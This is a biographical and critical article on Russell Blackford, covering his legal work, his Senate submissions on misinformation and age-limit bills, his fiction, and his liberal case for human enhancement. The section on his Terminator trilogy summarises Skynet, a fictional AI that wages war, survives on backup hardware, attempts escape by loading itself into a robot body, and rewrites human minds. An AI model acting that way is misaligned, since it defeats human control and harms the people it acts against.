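# Russell Blackford: Australian Philosopher, Lawyer and Science Fiction Writer

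## Education, legal practice and university posts

Russell Blackford (born 1954) is an Australian philosopher, lawyer, literary critic and novelist. With the Australian writer Damien Broderick, he edited *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), a collection of essays on machine minds (artificial systems that have, or are supposed to have, thoughts and experiences of their own). Much of his other philosophy concerns human enhancement, the use of technology to raise human capacities beyond what health requires. He also writes about transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. One of the more speculative proposals in this area is mind uploading, which would transfer or copy a living person's mind to computer hardware.

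Blackford approaches these subjects as a liberal in an old sense, following the political philosophy of John Stuart Mill and Joel Feinberg, which limits the state's right to interfere with individual choices. He named both men when he introduced himself to readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. In *The thesis of How We Became Post-Liberal* (2026), he wrote that no major party in the English-speaking countries now embraces this tradition.

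### Degrees in literature, law and philosophy

Blackford grew up around Newcastle, New South Wales, and earned an arts degree with first-class honours and a doctorate in English literature at the university there. According to his entry in AustLit, a database of Australian writing, his doctorate was on the supposed return to myth in modern fiction. He later earned a law degree, also with first-class honours, from the University of Melbourne.

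At Monash University, also in Melbourne, he then completed a master's degree in bioethics, the study of moral questions raised by medicine and the life sciences, and a second doctorate, in philosophy. *Russell Blackford*, his profile in the online philosophers' directory PhilPeople, dates the second doctorate to 2009, when he was in his mid-fifties. The bioethicist Justin Oakley supervised his thesis, "The philosophy of human enhancement". In *My submission re the Online Safety Amendment Bill* (2024), Blackford says the thesis applied liberal theory and the philosophy of law to some topical issues in bioethics.

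Blackford lists separate doctorates from Newcastle and Monash in *Russell Blackford*, a first-person note on the website of the philosophy podcast Plato's Cave. This is the clearest statement of his doctorates, as short biographies sometimes treat the two as one or mention only one.

### Public service, industrial relations and the law

Blackford moved to Melbourne in 1979 and stayed for about three decades. In his post for The Conversation, he called what followed a "somewhat tortuous career", with periods in universities, the Australian Public Service, industrial relations and legal practice. The Newcastle Writers Festival's event biography, *Russell Blackford*, describes a "distinguished career in academia, public policy management, and the legal profession". The two accounts are broadly compatible, but the festival's omits industrial relations. His own is more informative about his daily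 work and singles out courtroom advocacy.

Australian employers and unions have long argued over pay and conditions before national tribunals, where an industrial advocate presents one side's case. In a submission to a parliamentary committee, Blackford (2021) described extensive experience as an industrial advocate "in the federal jurisdiction". He then listed a job as a workplace relations solicitor with a major commercial firm in Melbourne, which AustLit names as Phillips Fox. He is admitted as a barrister and solicitor of the Supreme Court of Victoria and claims particular expertise in employment and anti-discrimination law.

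Blackford also wrote legal scholarship while practising law. The *Australian Law Journal* published his 27-page article "Judicial Power, Political Liberty and the Post-Industrial State" in 1997. In Australian constitutional law, "judicial power" is a technical term that distinguishes what courts may do from what parliaments and government agencies may do.

He taught English literature at Monash University in Melbourne and, much later, philosophy. He was also an honorary research associate in the university's school of literary, visual and performance studies. AustLit describes him as a full-time writer from 2001, which is only loosely accurate, because after that date he studied for his second doctorate and taught part-time in Monash's School of Philosophy and Bioethics. Metanexus' undated biography, *Russell Blackford*, mentions the part-time teaching, his fellowship of the Institute for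 Ethics and Emerging Technologies and his editing of *The Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

That biography describes him as living in Melbourne and already holding his philosophy doctorate, so he probably moved back to Newcastle in 2009 or later. *Russell Blackford*, a biography from the Wheeler Centre, a Melbourne literary centre, gives him a title at the University of Newcastle and lists *Intelligence Unbound* as forthcoming, so he must have had some connection there before the book came out in 2014.

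### The conjoint post

Blackford's title was Conjoint Lecturer, an honorary and unpaid university post. According to the University of Newcastle's page *Honorary and Conjoint Appointments*, these titles recognise people it does not employ who contribute to its teaching, research or professional leadership. Under its *Conjoint Appointment Guidelines*, appointees are normally active in at least two of three areas: teaching, research or academic leadership, and professional service or community engagement.

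Blackford rose from Conjoint Lecturer to Conjoint Senior Lecturer at the University of Newcastle at some point between about 2014 and August 2020, when a biography accompanying his Plato's Cave episode gave the senior title. The promotion raised his academic standing but brought no salary. Conjoint ranks mirror the paid ones. Under the university's current policy, a Conjoint Lecturer is at Level B and a Conjoint Senior Lecturer at Level C, and anyone seeking the higher title applies under the ordinary promotion rules.

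In both of his 2024 submissions, Blackford wrote that he had retired from paid employment but remained active in research and kept his honorary position at Newcastle. He signed an essay dated 25 January 2026 as Conjoint Senior Lecturer in Philosophy and posted it on his blog the following month. PhilPeople lists him under Newcastle as "Retired faculty", but that may just be the directory's nearest category for someone with an honorary title and no paid job, in which case the sources don't conflict.

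Judging by his own signature, which is the better evidence, he held the title in early 2026. The current University of Newcastle policy reserves conjoint titles for people who contribute through their employment with a formally affiliated organisation, which does not seem to cover a retired writer. Perhaps he holds the post on older terms.

### Redrafting the religious discrimination bill

Blackford left legal practice, but he still reads bills the way a solicitor does and sends his corrections to parliamentary committees. His 2021 submission, for example, dealt with the Australian government's proposed law against discrimination on the ground of "religious belief or activity". The bill defined that phrase to cover holding or not holding a religious belief, and engaging or not engaging in religious activity.

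Blackford tested the definition, which sounds even-handed, on an imaginary secular humanist who belongs to a humanist organisation and argues in public against religious doctrines. It protects her for merely lacking a belief, but does not clearly protect her for saying why she lacks it or for working against the influence of churches. It protects a believer's religious activity outright. He proposed adding two parts to the definition, one covering the communication of a statement of belief and the other covering activity reasonably connected with a lack of religious belief or a critical attitude to such belief.

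Blackford also objected to an explanatory note in the bill, which said that a "moderately expressed" religious view that does not incite hatred or violence is not vilification. He accepted that this was true but thought it seriously misleading, because an *immoderately* expressed view is not vilification either unless it incites hatred or violence. The word "moderately" has no legal effect, but an employer or a nervous official could easily take it for a condition. He wanted to replace it with "robustly". The government shelved the bill in February 2022, for reasons that had little to do with drafting.

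### "Serious harm" and the misinformation bill

In November 2024 Blackford posted two more submissions on his blog, both to Senate committees and about the internet. The longer one, dated 30 September, concerned the Communications Legislation Amendment (Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation) Bill 2024. The government argued that seriously harmful falsehoods were spreading online, that the industry's voluntary code had not dealt with them, and that the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, needed power to hold platforms to account. Blackford accepted that malicious false information can do very serious harm and said he was not opposed to parliament trying to restrict it, but he objected to how the bill would do so.

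Section 14, the definition of serious harm, mattered most, because the bill's duties applied to false content reasonably likely to cause or contribute to such harm. It had eight lettered items. Items (a) to (f) were kinds of harm, including harm to elections and to public health. Items (g) and (h) were thresholds: "significant and far-reaching consequences" for the community, or "severe consequences" for an individual. Blackford read the section as having two parts that must both hold:

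(a or b or c or d or e or f) **and** (g or h)

A harm counts as serious only if it is one of the six listed kinds and also reaches one of the two thresholds. Blackford had no doubt that this was the correct reading, but the items were lettered continuously from (a) to (h), and someone without legal training could take all eight as alternatives, so that any harm to public health, however slight, would qualify by itself. He had in mind platform staff designing compliance systems, ACMA's own officers and journalists, and he did not entirely trust the courts to read it correctly either. He proposed a very small change, which was to take (g) and (h) out of the list and letter them separately as a new (a) and (b), so that they clearly govern the other six.

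He also wanted the explanatory memorandum, the official guide that accompanies a bill, to include examples of what the definition would and would not cover. It would cover false reports of an imminent nuclear attack on Sydney that led to mass panic and a deadly stampede, but not widespread but mostly peaceful opposition to the government's handling of a public health crisis.

The second example is more difficult because the list included harm to public health, and a regulator could argue that mass refusal of a vaccine has far-reaching consequences even when people refuse peacefully. The new lettering clarifies how the parts of the definition fit together, but not how high the threshold is. Blackford partly concedes this. He warns of "concept creep", the tendency of words like "harm" to cover more and more, and admits that no wording can fully prevent it.

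Blackford argued that Australian laws limiting speech lead to over-restriction. These laws, he wrote, tend to combine sweeping prohibitions with equally broad exemptions, so nobody can tell in advance what remains lawful. A few people will test the boundary, but most will not, and their lawyers will advise them not to. A platform in that position protects itself by writing a code stricter than the law requires, and users' lawful posts are removed as a result. His argument does not depend on censors acting in bad faith, and he expressly declined to assume that they do.

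This account of incentives seems right, at least where a company faces penalties for leaving too much up and little comparable risk for taking too much down. It is unclear how large the effect would have been, because he cited no evidence from countries with similar laws and the bill never came into force.

His attack on ACMA's role is less careful. He called the regulator under this bill "an Orwellian Ministry of Truth", arguing that it could write a binding code for platforms whenever their own codes did not satisfy it. The government answered that the bill dealt with platforms' systems and gave ACMA no power to order the removal of individual posts. That weakens the comparison but doesn't settle the worry about indirect pressure.

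Blackford would still have had the regulator, ACMA, judge how platforms handle falsehood, but over a much smaller area. He proposed a bill perhaps half as long as the original, which ran to over 70 pages. His version would cover only false reports that could foreseeably cause extraordinary harm. Platforms would prepare plans for such cases and register them with ACMA, which would check whether the plans were likely to work. His bill would drop the requirements to publish risk assessments and media literacy plans.

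Blackford wanted the bill to go further in one respect, by ending its exemption for professional news content, because an error from a trusted outlet can be more dangerous than one from a stranger. His example was the early coverage of the October 2023 explosion at the al-Ahli hospital in Gaza, which he thought the *New York Times* and the BBC got badly wrong. This position is consistent with his focus on the harm rather than the speaker, but it is surprising from a defender of free speech. It would bring newspapers' online reporting within the platforms' plans, and the chilling effect he described would presumably apply there too.

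The government abandoned the bill in late November 2024, when it could not find a majority in the Senate.

### The social media age limit

The second submission, dated 21 November 2024, is much shorter and angrier in tone. It concerns the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024, which would stop children under 16 from holding accounts on many social media platforms. The government said the bill would protect children's mental health and wellbeing and support parents who were struggling to set limits alone. The committee allowed one day for public submissions, which Blackford called "astonishing and outrageous".

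Blackford took the bill's purpose to be therapeutic, since legislators blamed social media for a rise in mental health problems among young people. He allowed that they might be partly right, but said psychologists and psychiatrists disagreed sharply, citing the ongoing dispute between the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his critics. Without a scientific consensus, he argued, there was "no sound basis" for a law with such grave effects on the freedom of young people and their parents. He added that even if some regulation proved justified, it need not be a blanket ban.

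Consensus is a demanding standard. Governments regularly act on contested evidence, and if the harm is real, waiting lets it continue. A liberal can reply that whoever wants to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. But Mill expressly excluded children from his principle of liberty, so the reply is weaker here than it would be for a law about adults. It is stronger as a defence of the parents, whose decisions the ban overrides.

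The remaining objection was about adults. To keep out everyone under 16, a platform has to establish everyone else's age, and Blackford feared that every Australian user would have to give up private information to prove their age. He saw this as another step towards "authoritarian surveillance societies". Each step had its own rationale, but he found them frightening taken together. He added that the problem might be avoidable, but that nobody should take that on trust.

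He asked the Senate to shelve the bill indefinitely. Parliament passed it about a week later, with an amendment that bars platforms from accepting only government identification as proof of age. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025.

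## Science fiction and literary criticism

Blackford was publishing fiction and criticism a quarter of a century before he finished his philosophy doctorate. He wrote both science fiction and fantasy, and the only story that won him prizes is a fantasy with no technology in it. But altered bodies appear in his fiction by 1985, long before he studied bioethics.

### Early fiction

His first novel, *The Tempting of the Witch King* (1983), is a 265-page paperback fantasy. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Blackford, Russell* has "Witch King" in its text but "Witch Queen" in its list of his books. "King" is correct according to the bibliographic records in Author Wars' *The Tempting of the Witch King* and Worlds Without End's *The Tempting of the Witch King*. The publisher, a small Melbourne press called Cory & Collins, also goes by Void because it put the logo of its Void series on the spine.

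The encyclopedia describes the book as "ironic fantasy" and as Blackford's only novel. It also lists four film tie-in novels by him, so the second description is correct only if tie-ins are excluded. The book was nominated for a Ditmar, an award that members of the Australian national science fiction convention vote on.

According to the encyclopedia, "Glass Reptile Breakout" (1985) may be his best science fiction. It is a story about self-healing teenagers in the style of cyberpunk, the 1980s strain of science fiction about computers, altered bodies and street life. Damien Broderick published it in his anthology *Strange Attractors*, and in 1990 the critic Van Ikin borrowed its title for his own anthology.

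"The Sword of God" (1996) is set in ancient Palmyra, in Syria, where a sorcerer helps Queen Zenobia against the Roman Empire, according to the summary in Uchronia's *The Sword of God*. The story won the Ditmar Award and the jury-judged Aurealis Award. AustLit's *The Sword of God* lists three later anthologies that reprinted it and its dedication to Broderick.

Blackford soon published two more science fiction stories. "Lucent Carbon" (1997) earned nominations for the same two awards, and "The Soldier in the Machine" appeared in *Dreaming Down-Under* (1998), an anthology of Australian fiction edited by Jack Dann and Janeen Webb. He returned to fantasy with "The King with Three Daughters" (2000), about a troll-slayer searching for three missing princesses.

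### The Terminator trilogy

Blackford's longest treatment of hostile machines is *The New John Connor Chronicles*, three novels that continue the film *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). In the films, a military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors with robots called Terminators, some of which can pass for human. It also sends Terminators back in time to kill Sarah Connor and her son John, the future leader of the human resistance. In the second film, the Connors raid Cyberdyne, the company whose research would lead to Skynet, and destroy its work.

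The first volume, *Dark Futures* (2002), follows two histories that branch from a single decision. In "John's World", Sarah goes after Cyberdyne, as in the film. In "Skynet's World", she decides not to, and nuclear war comes in 1997. Reviews from My Couch's *'Terminator' flashback*, a fan's review, credits Blackford with the first Terminator story in which history explicitly splits because of a character's choice rather than a time traveller's arrival. The raid on Cyberdyne doesn't save John's World for good. In 2001 a shape-shifting machine called the T-XA arrives from a future in which the war came in 2021, and five human soldiers arrive in pursuit of it.

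Skynet is hard to destroy because it is software. In *An Evil Hour* (2003), the resistance storms its Colorado base in 2029 and smashes the hardware, but Skynet survives on another system in a mountain near Madrid. In the different future of *Times of Trouble* (2003), Skynet has not prepared a second system and realises too late that it could have. It loads a simplified version of itself into a T-XA's body and tries to flee through a time machine, but John's side sabotages the escape. By the third book, John has concluded that he must stop Skynet in every timeline, because any surviving version could send Terminators into the others. The fan scholar Clayton Barr retells the plots of both novels closely in studies of the same names.

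In these books, both machines and people can be made to change sides. The resistance captures Terminators and reprograms them to fight on the human side. One of them, Eve, travels back to fetch the teenage John to help his older self. The T-XA rewrites the minds of Cyberdyne's executives so that they will work to build Skynet, and one of them, Charles Layton, gains the power to convert others. Rosanna Monk, the company's leading scientist, eventually fights off the change.

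Blackford's humans do wrong too. After Skynet falls in 2029, warlords who had saved munitions for this moment attack their former allies. The older John Connor, having agreed with other resistance leaders to destroy every Terminator within a year, sends Terminators against the warlords. Barr points out that the novels never show whether he keeps this agreement.

The five soldiers, known as Specialists, have extra strength and heal quickly. The most important is the heroine, Jade, who grew up unusually fast and now ages slowly. Barr sees her as the fulfilment of Extropianism, an early form of transhumanism that looked to science for near-immortality. Blackford thanks members of the Extropians' email list in the acknowledgements to *Times of Trouble*, so he was in touch with transhumanists by 2003 at the latest.

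Reviewers have admired the ideas more than the prose. The site Reviews from My Couch found the first book clear about time travel but complained of broad characters and sometimes bland dialogue, which the reviewer attributed to its young-adult style. The site's review of *An Evil Hour* found the time travel logical but called the book "even more overwritten" and said a remarkable share of its 368 pages went to arrangements between Colorado and Washington.

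### *Kong Reborn*

Byron Preiss, whose New York imprint ibooks published the trilogy, then offered Blackford a novel about cloning King Kong. In *Interview with Russell Blackford (2018)*, Blackford told a fan who writes as The Boy Who Cried Godzilla that the idea was not his and that other people had already produced a proposal, an outline and some draft chapters. He wrote the book between 2003 and mid-2005, reading a lot of Michael Crichton and hoping to absorb the pacing of *Jurassic Park*.

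Wikizilla, an online encyclopedia of giant monsters, describes the plot of *Kong Reborn* in detail. Jack Denham, grandson of the showman who brought the original Kong to New York, runs a biotechnology company and obtains some of the ape's dried blood. His scientists recover 70% of the genome and fill the gaps with DNA from living apes. A gorilla named Matthilde carries the foetus for as long as she can, and it then finishes developing in an artificial womb.

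A rival tycoon, Charlton Hemming, has the better legal claim to the blood and sues. Under the settlement, Hemming will pay to take the unhappy young Kong to Skull Island in return for shared control of the animal and half of the useful genes they find there. He then hires assassins to kill the expedition.

In *Blackford publishes Kong Reborn* (2005), his announcement of the novel, Blackford promised a sympathetic discussion of cloning and genetically modified food. "Just for once," he wrote, "this is not a bioconservative thriller about genetic science." A bioconservative opposes using biotechnology to remake living things, especially humans. The plot mostly fits Blackford's description. Denham's company sells a nearly drought-proof millet to four African countries, and dinosaurs cause most of the deaths.

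Cloning does harm Kong, however. The scientists make a lonely animal that New York cannot house, and he wrecks his enclosure before they find him a home. Blackford told his interviewer that his recent master's degree in bioethics shows in the book, for instance in a passage about using human DNA in the clone. The novel seems to present cloning as acceptable in itself, but the cloner as responsible for the creature's welfare.

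### Blackford as a critic

Blackford co-edited *Contrary Modes*, the academic papers from the 1985 World Science Fiction Convention in Melbourne. That year he and David King also edited *Urban Fantasies*, a collection of stories. He helped found the second series of *Australian Science Fiction Review*, and his articles there won him the 1989 William Atheling Jr. Award, the Ditmars' prize for criticism, according to AustLit.

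The SF Encyclopedia lists two Atheling awards for him, but the Science Fiction Awards Database lists three. Two of the three were for "Debased and Lascivious" in 1987 and, in a tie, for *Strange Constellations* in 2000. The two prizes for "The Sword of God" bring his total to five wins.

*Strange Constellations* (1999), which Blackford wrote with Van Ikin and the novelist Sean McMullen, is a history of Australian science fiction. It covers authors who spent a substantial part of their careers in the genre, which it defines broadly enough to include utopias, political thrillers and some supernatural horror. It focuses on work with a scientific outlook, so it doesn't try to cover fantasy fully. Blackford's own most successful story is therefore near the edge of the book's scope.

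He returned to this history in September 2002, when he reviewed Broderick's *Transcension* and Greg Egan's *Schild's Ladder* for *Australian Book Review*. He opened by claiming that Australian science fiction had enjoyed an "extraordinary renaissance" since 1990. Before then, he wrote, only a few writers, notably Broderick, George Turner and A. Bertram Chandler, had sold regularly in Britain and the United States, and local publishing depended largely on small presses. He named two, including Cory & Collins, which had published his own first novel.

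Blackford was not a detached judge of Damien Broderick's *Transcension*. He had already dedicated a story to Broderick and written a short book about him, *Hyperdreams: Damien Broderick's Space/Time Fiction* (1998), which the SF Encyclopedia calls a "sympathetic analysis".

### Damien Broderick

Broderick (1944–2025) was a Melbourne-born novelist, critic and popular science writer who sold his first story at 20. He made his name with *The Dreaming Dragons* (1980), the first of several novels to win him a Ditmar. Rich Horton writes in the Black Gate obituary *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* that Broderick seems to have coined the term "virtual reality" in *The Judas Mandala* (1982).

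Like Blackford, Damien Broderick held a doctorate in a literary subject, the semiotics of fiction and science. His most influential critical book, *Reading by Starlight* (1995), introduced the "megatext", the shared stock of plots, terms and images that almost every science fiction story draws on. Knowing the megatext lets readers follow a story without having starships or androids explained, and helps writers avoid reinventing old ideas.

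Broderick also wrote about machine intelligence before Blackford addressed it as a philosopher. *The Spike* (1997) is a study of the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes too fast for people to foresee what follows.

By 2013, Blackford and Broderick had worked on each other's writing for decades. Broderick published Blackford's "Glass Reptile Breakout" in 1985, and in 2010 he edited *Chained to the Alien*, a selection from the magazine Blackford had helped to found. The SF Encyclopedia entry on Broderick is signed in part by "RuB", probably Blackford. Their next project was *Intelligence Unbound*. Broderick died in Portugal on 19 April 2025, at the age of 80.

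### *Science Fiction and the Moral Imagination*

Springer published Blackford's main critical book in 2017 in its "Science and Fiction" series. The SF Encyclopedia mistakenly lists another book from the series, *Consciousness and Science Fiction* (2018), under his name. Springer's record gives Broderick as the author. The encyclopedia's entry on Broderick omits the book, so it was evidently added to Blackford's entry instead.

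Blackford's *Science Fiction and the Moral Imagination* starts from the claim that science fiction arose in the nineteenth century, when science and industry were changing daily life and people realised that further advances could transform the world. Writers began to imagine futures very unlike the present. Springer's description of the book adds that such futures bring "a new set of ethical challenges and new forms of ethics".

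Science fiction can pose new problems for existing morality, or it can imagine new forms of ethics. If engineers build a conscious machine and want to switch it off, people can argue about this with the morality they already have, by asking whether it would be wrong to kill such a being. A society with a new form of ethics, whether human or alien, might have stopped asking that question or find it absurd. Blackford's *Science Fiction and the Moral Imagination* (2017) has a chapter titled "Future and Alien Moralities". Imagining new forms of ethics is the more ambitious use of the genre and probably the harder one to do well, since readers will judge the invented morality by their own.

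The title of another chapter, "Morality, Science Fiction, and Enabling Form", suggests that the genre helps writers raise moral questions without committing them to particular answers. That would fit the range of the chapter on "Technophiles, Technophobes, and Renegades" and Blackford's own practice in *Kong Reborn*, which uses the conventions of an anti-cloning thriller to defend cloning.

He deals with conscious machines and altered humans in successive chapters. "Aliens, Robots, Mutants, and Others" puts the robot among the strangers, beings whose claim on us is in doubt because they are not like us. "Going Inward" turns to human enhancement, where the people who change are ourselves. (He makes his philosophical case on enhancement elsewhere.)

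The Terminator novels show how the two subjects bear on each other. The T-XA plainly wrongs Charles Layton when it rewrites his mind, because it replaces his own aims. The resistance does something very similar to Eve. If she also had a mind of her own, the resistance wronged her, and the agreement to destroy every Terminator within a year looks like a plan to kill soldiers once they have won the war. If she had no mind, the agreement is a plan to dispose of dangerous equipment. Barr calls the reprogrammed Terminators "useful tools", which implies that they have no minds.

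Jade's body is further from the human norm than Eve's appears to be, yet nobody in the story doubts that Jade is a person, and John falls in love with her. Her mind is what matters, and it would be odd to apply a different test to Eve just because engineers built her.

But a novelist decides what Eve is, so philosophers cannot treat a story as evidence that any actual machine is conscious. They can still use fiction to work out what we would owe a conscious machine, and a story can make readers care about one.

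The warmest praise for the book came from the American novelist and physicist Gregory Benford, who called it "a seasoned, balanced analysis of a major issue". His comment is an endorsement on Blackford's Springer page rather than a review. Benford already knew Blackford's work, having included one of his stories in the anthology *Microcosms* (2004), and Blackford had published an essay on time travel with Benford's novel *Timescape* in its title.

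Timothy Dolan, a futures researcher, cited the book in the opening sentence of *Science Fiction as Moral Allegory* (2020), where he argued that an extraordinary amount of science fiction has moral content and that this content reflects the concerns of its time. The Science Fiction Awards Database also records a nomination for Australia's Atheling award in 2018, more than thirty years after Blackford first won it.

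## Human enhancement, liberalism and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

Blackford moved into bioethics while he was still writing novels. His paper "Thinking about Cloning: A Reply to Judith Thomson" appeared in the *Journal of Law and Medicine* in 2001, a year before his first Terminator novel. The *Monash Bioethics Review* published "Human Cloning and 'Posthuman' Society" in 2005, the same year as his novel *Kong Reborn*. "Stem Cell Research on Other Worlds", which denies that embryos have a right to life, followed in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2006.

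### Cloning, embryos and "nature"

By 2006 Blackford was defending cloning by comparing it with in vitro fertilisation (IVF). IVF children also owe their existence to a technical procedure, and nobody thinks they matter less for it. He argued that people deserve concern and respect for traits such as the ability to suffer and reason, and that how they were conceived is irrelevant. The same reasoning counts against a right to life for early embryos, which can do neither. But he opposed creating one-off non-human persons, such as a pig-man, because they might live in alienation and loneliness, roughly as Kong does in Blackford's novel.

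Another 2006 paper, "Sinning against Nature", challenged the complaint that certain sexual practices and new technologies are unnatural. According to a summary on PhilPeople, the paper considers what "nature" might mean. If nature is everything that exists, nothing can go against it. If it is whatever isn't artificial, medicine goes against it too. Some philosophers appeal instead to "proper" human functioning, but it is very hard to say what makes a function proper.

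Blackford then suggested a meaning closer to what troubles people. A practice seems to sin against nature when it threatens the background conditions of human choices. For example, people plan their careers and marriages on the assumption that they will grow old and die within a century. He thought this explained much of the hostility but did not justify it, and that such arguments can appeal to people more than they deserve to.

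The critics could accept his explanation and still reply that people are right to protect the conditions that give their choices meaning. The philosopher Stephen Holland has argued along these lines, and Blackford later answered that the threat to those conditions is too slight to override ordinary liberal assumptions.

In 2009 Blackford replied to the utilitarian Peter Singer, who had imagined a life-extending drug that would fail to produce the greatest sum of happiness over time, and concluded that we should not develop it. Blackford thought this was the wrong test because it leads to the "total view", which adds up everyone's happiness, including that of people who will exist only if we make a particular choice. He asked which policy would be more benevolent, and decided in favour of the drug even on Singer's assumptions. His argument works only if morality has aims besides maximising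 happiness, as Blackford believes and a strict utilitarian denies.

### The IEET and its journal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded the IEET in 2004 to support thinkers who study the social effects of new technology, especially human enhancement, according to an IEET newsletter (2005). The IEET's *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) describes the institute's outlook as "technoprogressive", the view that technology can improve human life if it is safe and equitably distributed.

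Blackford must have become an IEET fellow within about a year of the institute's founding, because its October 2005 newsletter lists him among the returning fellows for 2005–06. Some online biographies wrongly date his fellowship to 2008, perhaps because he took over the institute's journal that year. IEET's *Senior Fellows* page lists him under "Fellows", but this is weak evidence that he is still active there, since the entry calls him the journal's editor, a post he left in 2021.

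In *Transhumanism and The Journal of Evolution and Technology* (2014), Blackford traces JET to 1998, when the World Transhumanist Association published it as *The Journal of Transhumanism*. It moved to the IEET in November 2004. His predecessors as editor-in-chief were Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Mark Walker and Hughes.

Blackford set out his aims in an editorial that December, *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (2008). He thought it plausible that humans were starting a new form of evolution, driven by technologies that change bodies and minds from within. He invited submissions from both sceptics and enthusiasts, in almost any discipline, though he said JET would never cater for the readers of *The New Atlantis*, which he called technophobic. He particularly wanted radical proponents of technology to develop their visions in detail, so that admirers and critics could examine them in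 their strongest form. He rejected most submissions because they fell short of the journal's standard.

In *Seven Years and Counting* (2015), Blackford counted thirteen issues under his editorship, with special issues on subjects such as machine intelligence, nonhuman personhood and Nietzsche. According to Babeș-Bolyai University's short biography of him, his editorship ended in 2021 and the journal is now called the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. The journal had taken that name by December 2021, when it published an essay by Blackford on radical enhancement.

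### What a liberal state may forbid

*Humanity Enhanced: Genetic Choice and the Challenge for Liberal Democracies* (2014) is a revised and expanded version of Blackford's Monash thesis, according to his biography for the 2026 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy. Some records call the thesis "The philosophy of human enhancement", perhaps a working title, but Monash put it online in 2021 as *Human Enhancement: The Challenge to Liberal Tolerance*. Blackford argues that fear of genetic technology threatens liberal democracy more than the technology does, because it tempts governments to ban whatever alarms people.

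The book covers three ways of choosing a child's genes: reproductive cloning, the genetic engineering of embryos, and preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test IVF embryos before implanting one. Blackford applies Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict people's conduct to prevent harm to others. In a passage quoted in BioNews' review of the book, he denies that it is the "business of the state to make us virtuous". He also argues that a majority may not write an esoteric moral system into law. On this view, a government may forbid a genetic choice that would seriously harm someone, but not one that merely offends most voters' religion.

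The non-identity problem, which Blackford discusses at length, makes harm unusually hard to identify here. Suppose a couple use PGD to pick one embryo out of five. If they had chosen differently, the resulting child would not exist, so it is hard to see how the choice harmed the child unless its life is worse than no life at all. Cloning raises the same problem, but genetic engineering often doesn't, because if doctors alter an embryo badly, the same child would have existed and been healthier without the alteration. The harm principle therefore applies most straightforwardly to unsafe engineering.

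Blackford also argues that some enhancements would benefit children so much that it could be right to pressure parents to use them. *Humanity enhanced* (Mcdowell-Naylor, 2016), a favourable review, goes further, describing the third chapter as a case for compulsory enhancement. Although this is surprising in a defender of genetic choice, liberals have long let the state overrule parents for a child's sake, for example by making schooling compulsory.

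The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that parents who design a child's genes reduce the child's autonomy and make it harder for the child to see itself as other people's equal. Blackford doesn't dismiss the concern, but he doubts that it justifies a ban. The Progress Educational Trust's review, *Humanity Enhanced*, presents his case through a comparison: parents already sign children up for sports teams and music lessons, so why is it so different to give them a gene that makes them good at football or the saxophone?

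Habermas replies that a teenager can give up the saxophone and argue with the parents who insisted on it, but cannot argue with a gene. The difference is real but smaller than it looks, since much of early upbringing is irreversible too and a musical gift doesn't oblige anyone to play. Habermas's objection is stronger when parents try to shape a child's character. Blackford considered that case in *Genetically engineered people*, a short response that Cambridge University Press put online in 2016. He agreed with Mark Walker that there is no moral difference between using genes and using upbringing to make children more likely to be truthful, caring and just.

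**Inequality.** Rich parents will probably be able to buy enhancements first. Blackford replies that parents already use their money and position to help their children, and asks why genetic advantages should be a special case. He argues that the fault is in how a society distributes benefits. He rejects the view, associated with John Rawls, that an inequality is acceptable if it also helps the worst off, and instead trusts liberal democracies to restrain capitalist competition. The Progress Educational Trust reviewer calls such restraint "unlikely".

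This is the most damaging published criticism of the book. If the remedy for genetic inequality is political, Blackford's case for tolerance depends partly on governments that may never provide that remedy. His comparison with ordinary parental spending shows that many critics are inconsistent, but they could resolve the inconsistency by objecting to both.

### Four principles and a test case

The last chapter gives four principles for lawmakers, which BioNews summarises. Lawmakers should have a compelling case before they restrict a technology, define any restriction narrowly, prefer easily revised administrative guidelines to sweeping legislation, and avoid attaching moral stigma to the people involved. Blackford also favoured narrow laws in his 2024 Senate submissions.

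Suppose a couple want doctors to edit an IVF embryo so that their child will age slowly. If the edit carries a high risk of cancer, the state has a compelling reason to stop it, because the same child would have been healthier without it. On Blackford's principles, a regulator should forbid that procedure rather than all embryo editing, and lift the ban if the procedure becomes safe. The government should not denounce the parents' wish as an offence against human dignity.

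Once the edit is safe, the other objections are weaker. Slower ageing would give the child more time to choose how to live, so it is hard to see it as a loss of autonomy. Calling the edit unnatural doesn't show that it harms anyone. But inequality remains a concern if only the rich can afford the treatment. Blackford would try to change how it is distributed rather than ban it, since a ban would deprive everyone. A government that could not widen access would face a harder choice than his principles suggest.

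Blackford rejects the distinction between therapy and enhancement as a legal boundary, though many people would allow the edit only as therapy. In a 2024 chapter, "Truth or Trouble?", he accepts that there are plausible ways to draw the line, but thinks it has little or no moral significance and limited value for regulators. An edit that slows ageing, for example, could fall on either side, because some scientists now regard ageing as a disease.

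The BioNews reviewer also thought that Blackford reduced too much to individual liberty and harm, and neglected people's dependence on one another. Mcdowell-Naylor felt that he avoided deeper questions about human nature. Blackford took up both subjects in later work.

### Radical enhancement

In *At the Dawn of a Great Transition* (2021), Blackford asks whether we should want technology to take human capacities far beyond anything yet seen, for example by letting people live for thousands of years. The philosopher Nicholas Agar calls this radical enhancement and rejects it, though he supports moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to what humans can do now. Blackford is more open to radical enhancement and explains why in *Destiny and Desire* (2021), an essay that draws on the book.

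Blackford begins by saying that it is reasonable to be unhappy with a body that natural selection did not design for its owner's purposes, though critics often suspect that anyone who wants to change human nature must hate or despise it. Selection has little effect on what happens to us after we have had children, so most scientists regard our decline in old age as a side effect of evolution. He thinks nothing obliges us to accept this decline, or to "remain human" at all. He had held a similar view since at least 2007, when he praised a writer named Fenton for arguing that distinctively human traits need no protection from change.

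Blackford thinks Agar's better argument concerns transformative choices, which change the values by which a person later judges them. Someone who chose to live for a thousand years might be glad of it afterwards only because the experience had altered what they cared about. Blackford answers that people make such choices all the time, when they have children or train as doctors, and can do so because their present values include some openness to change.

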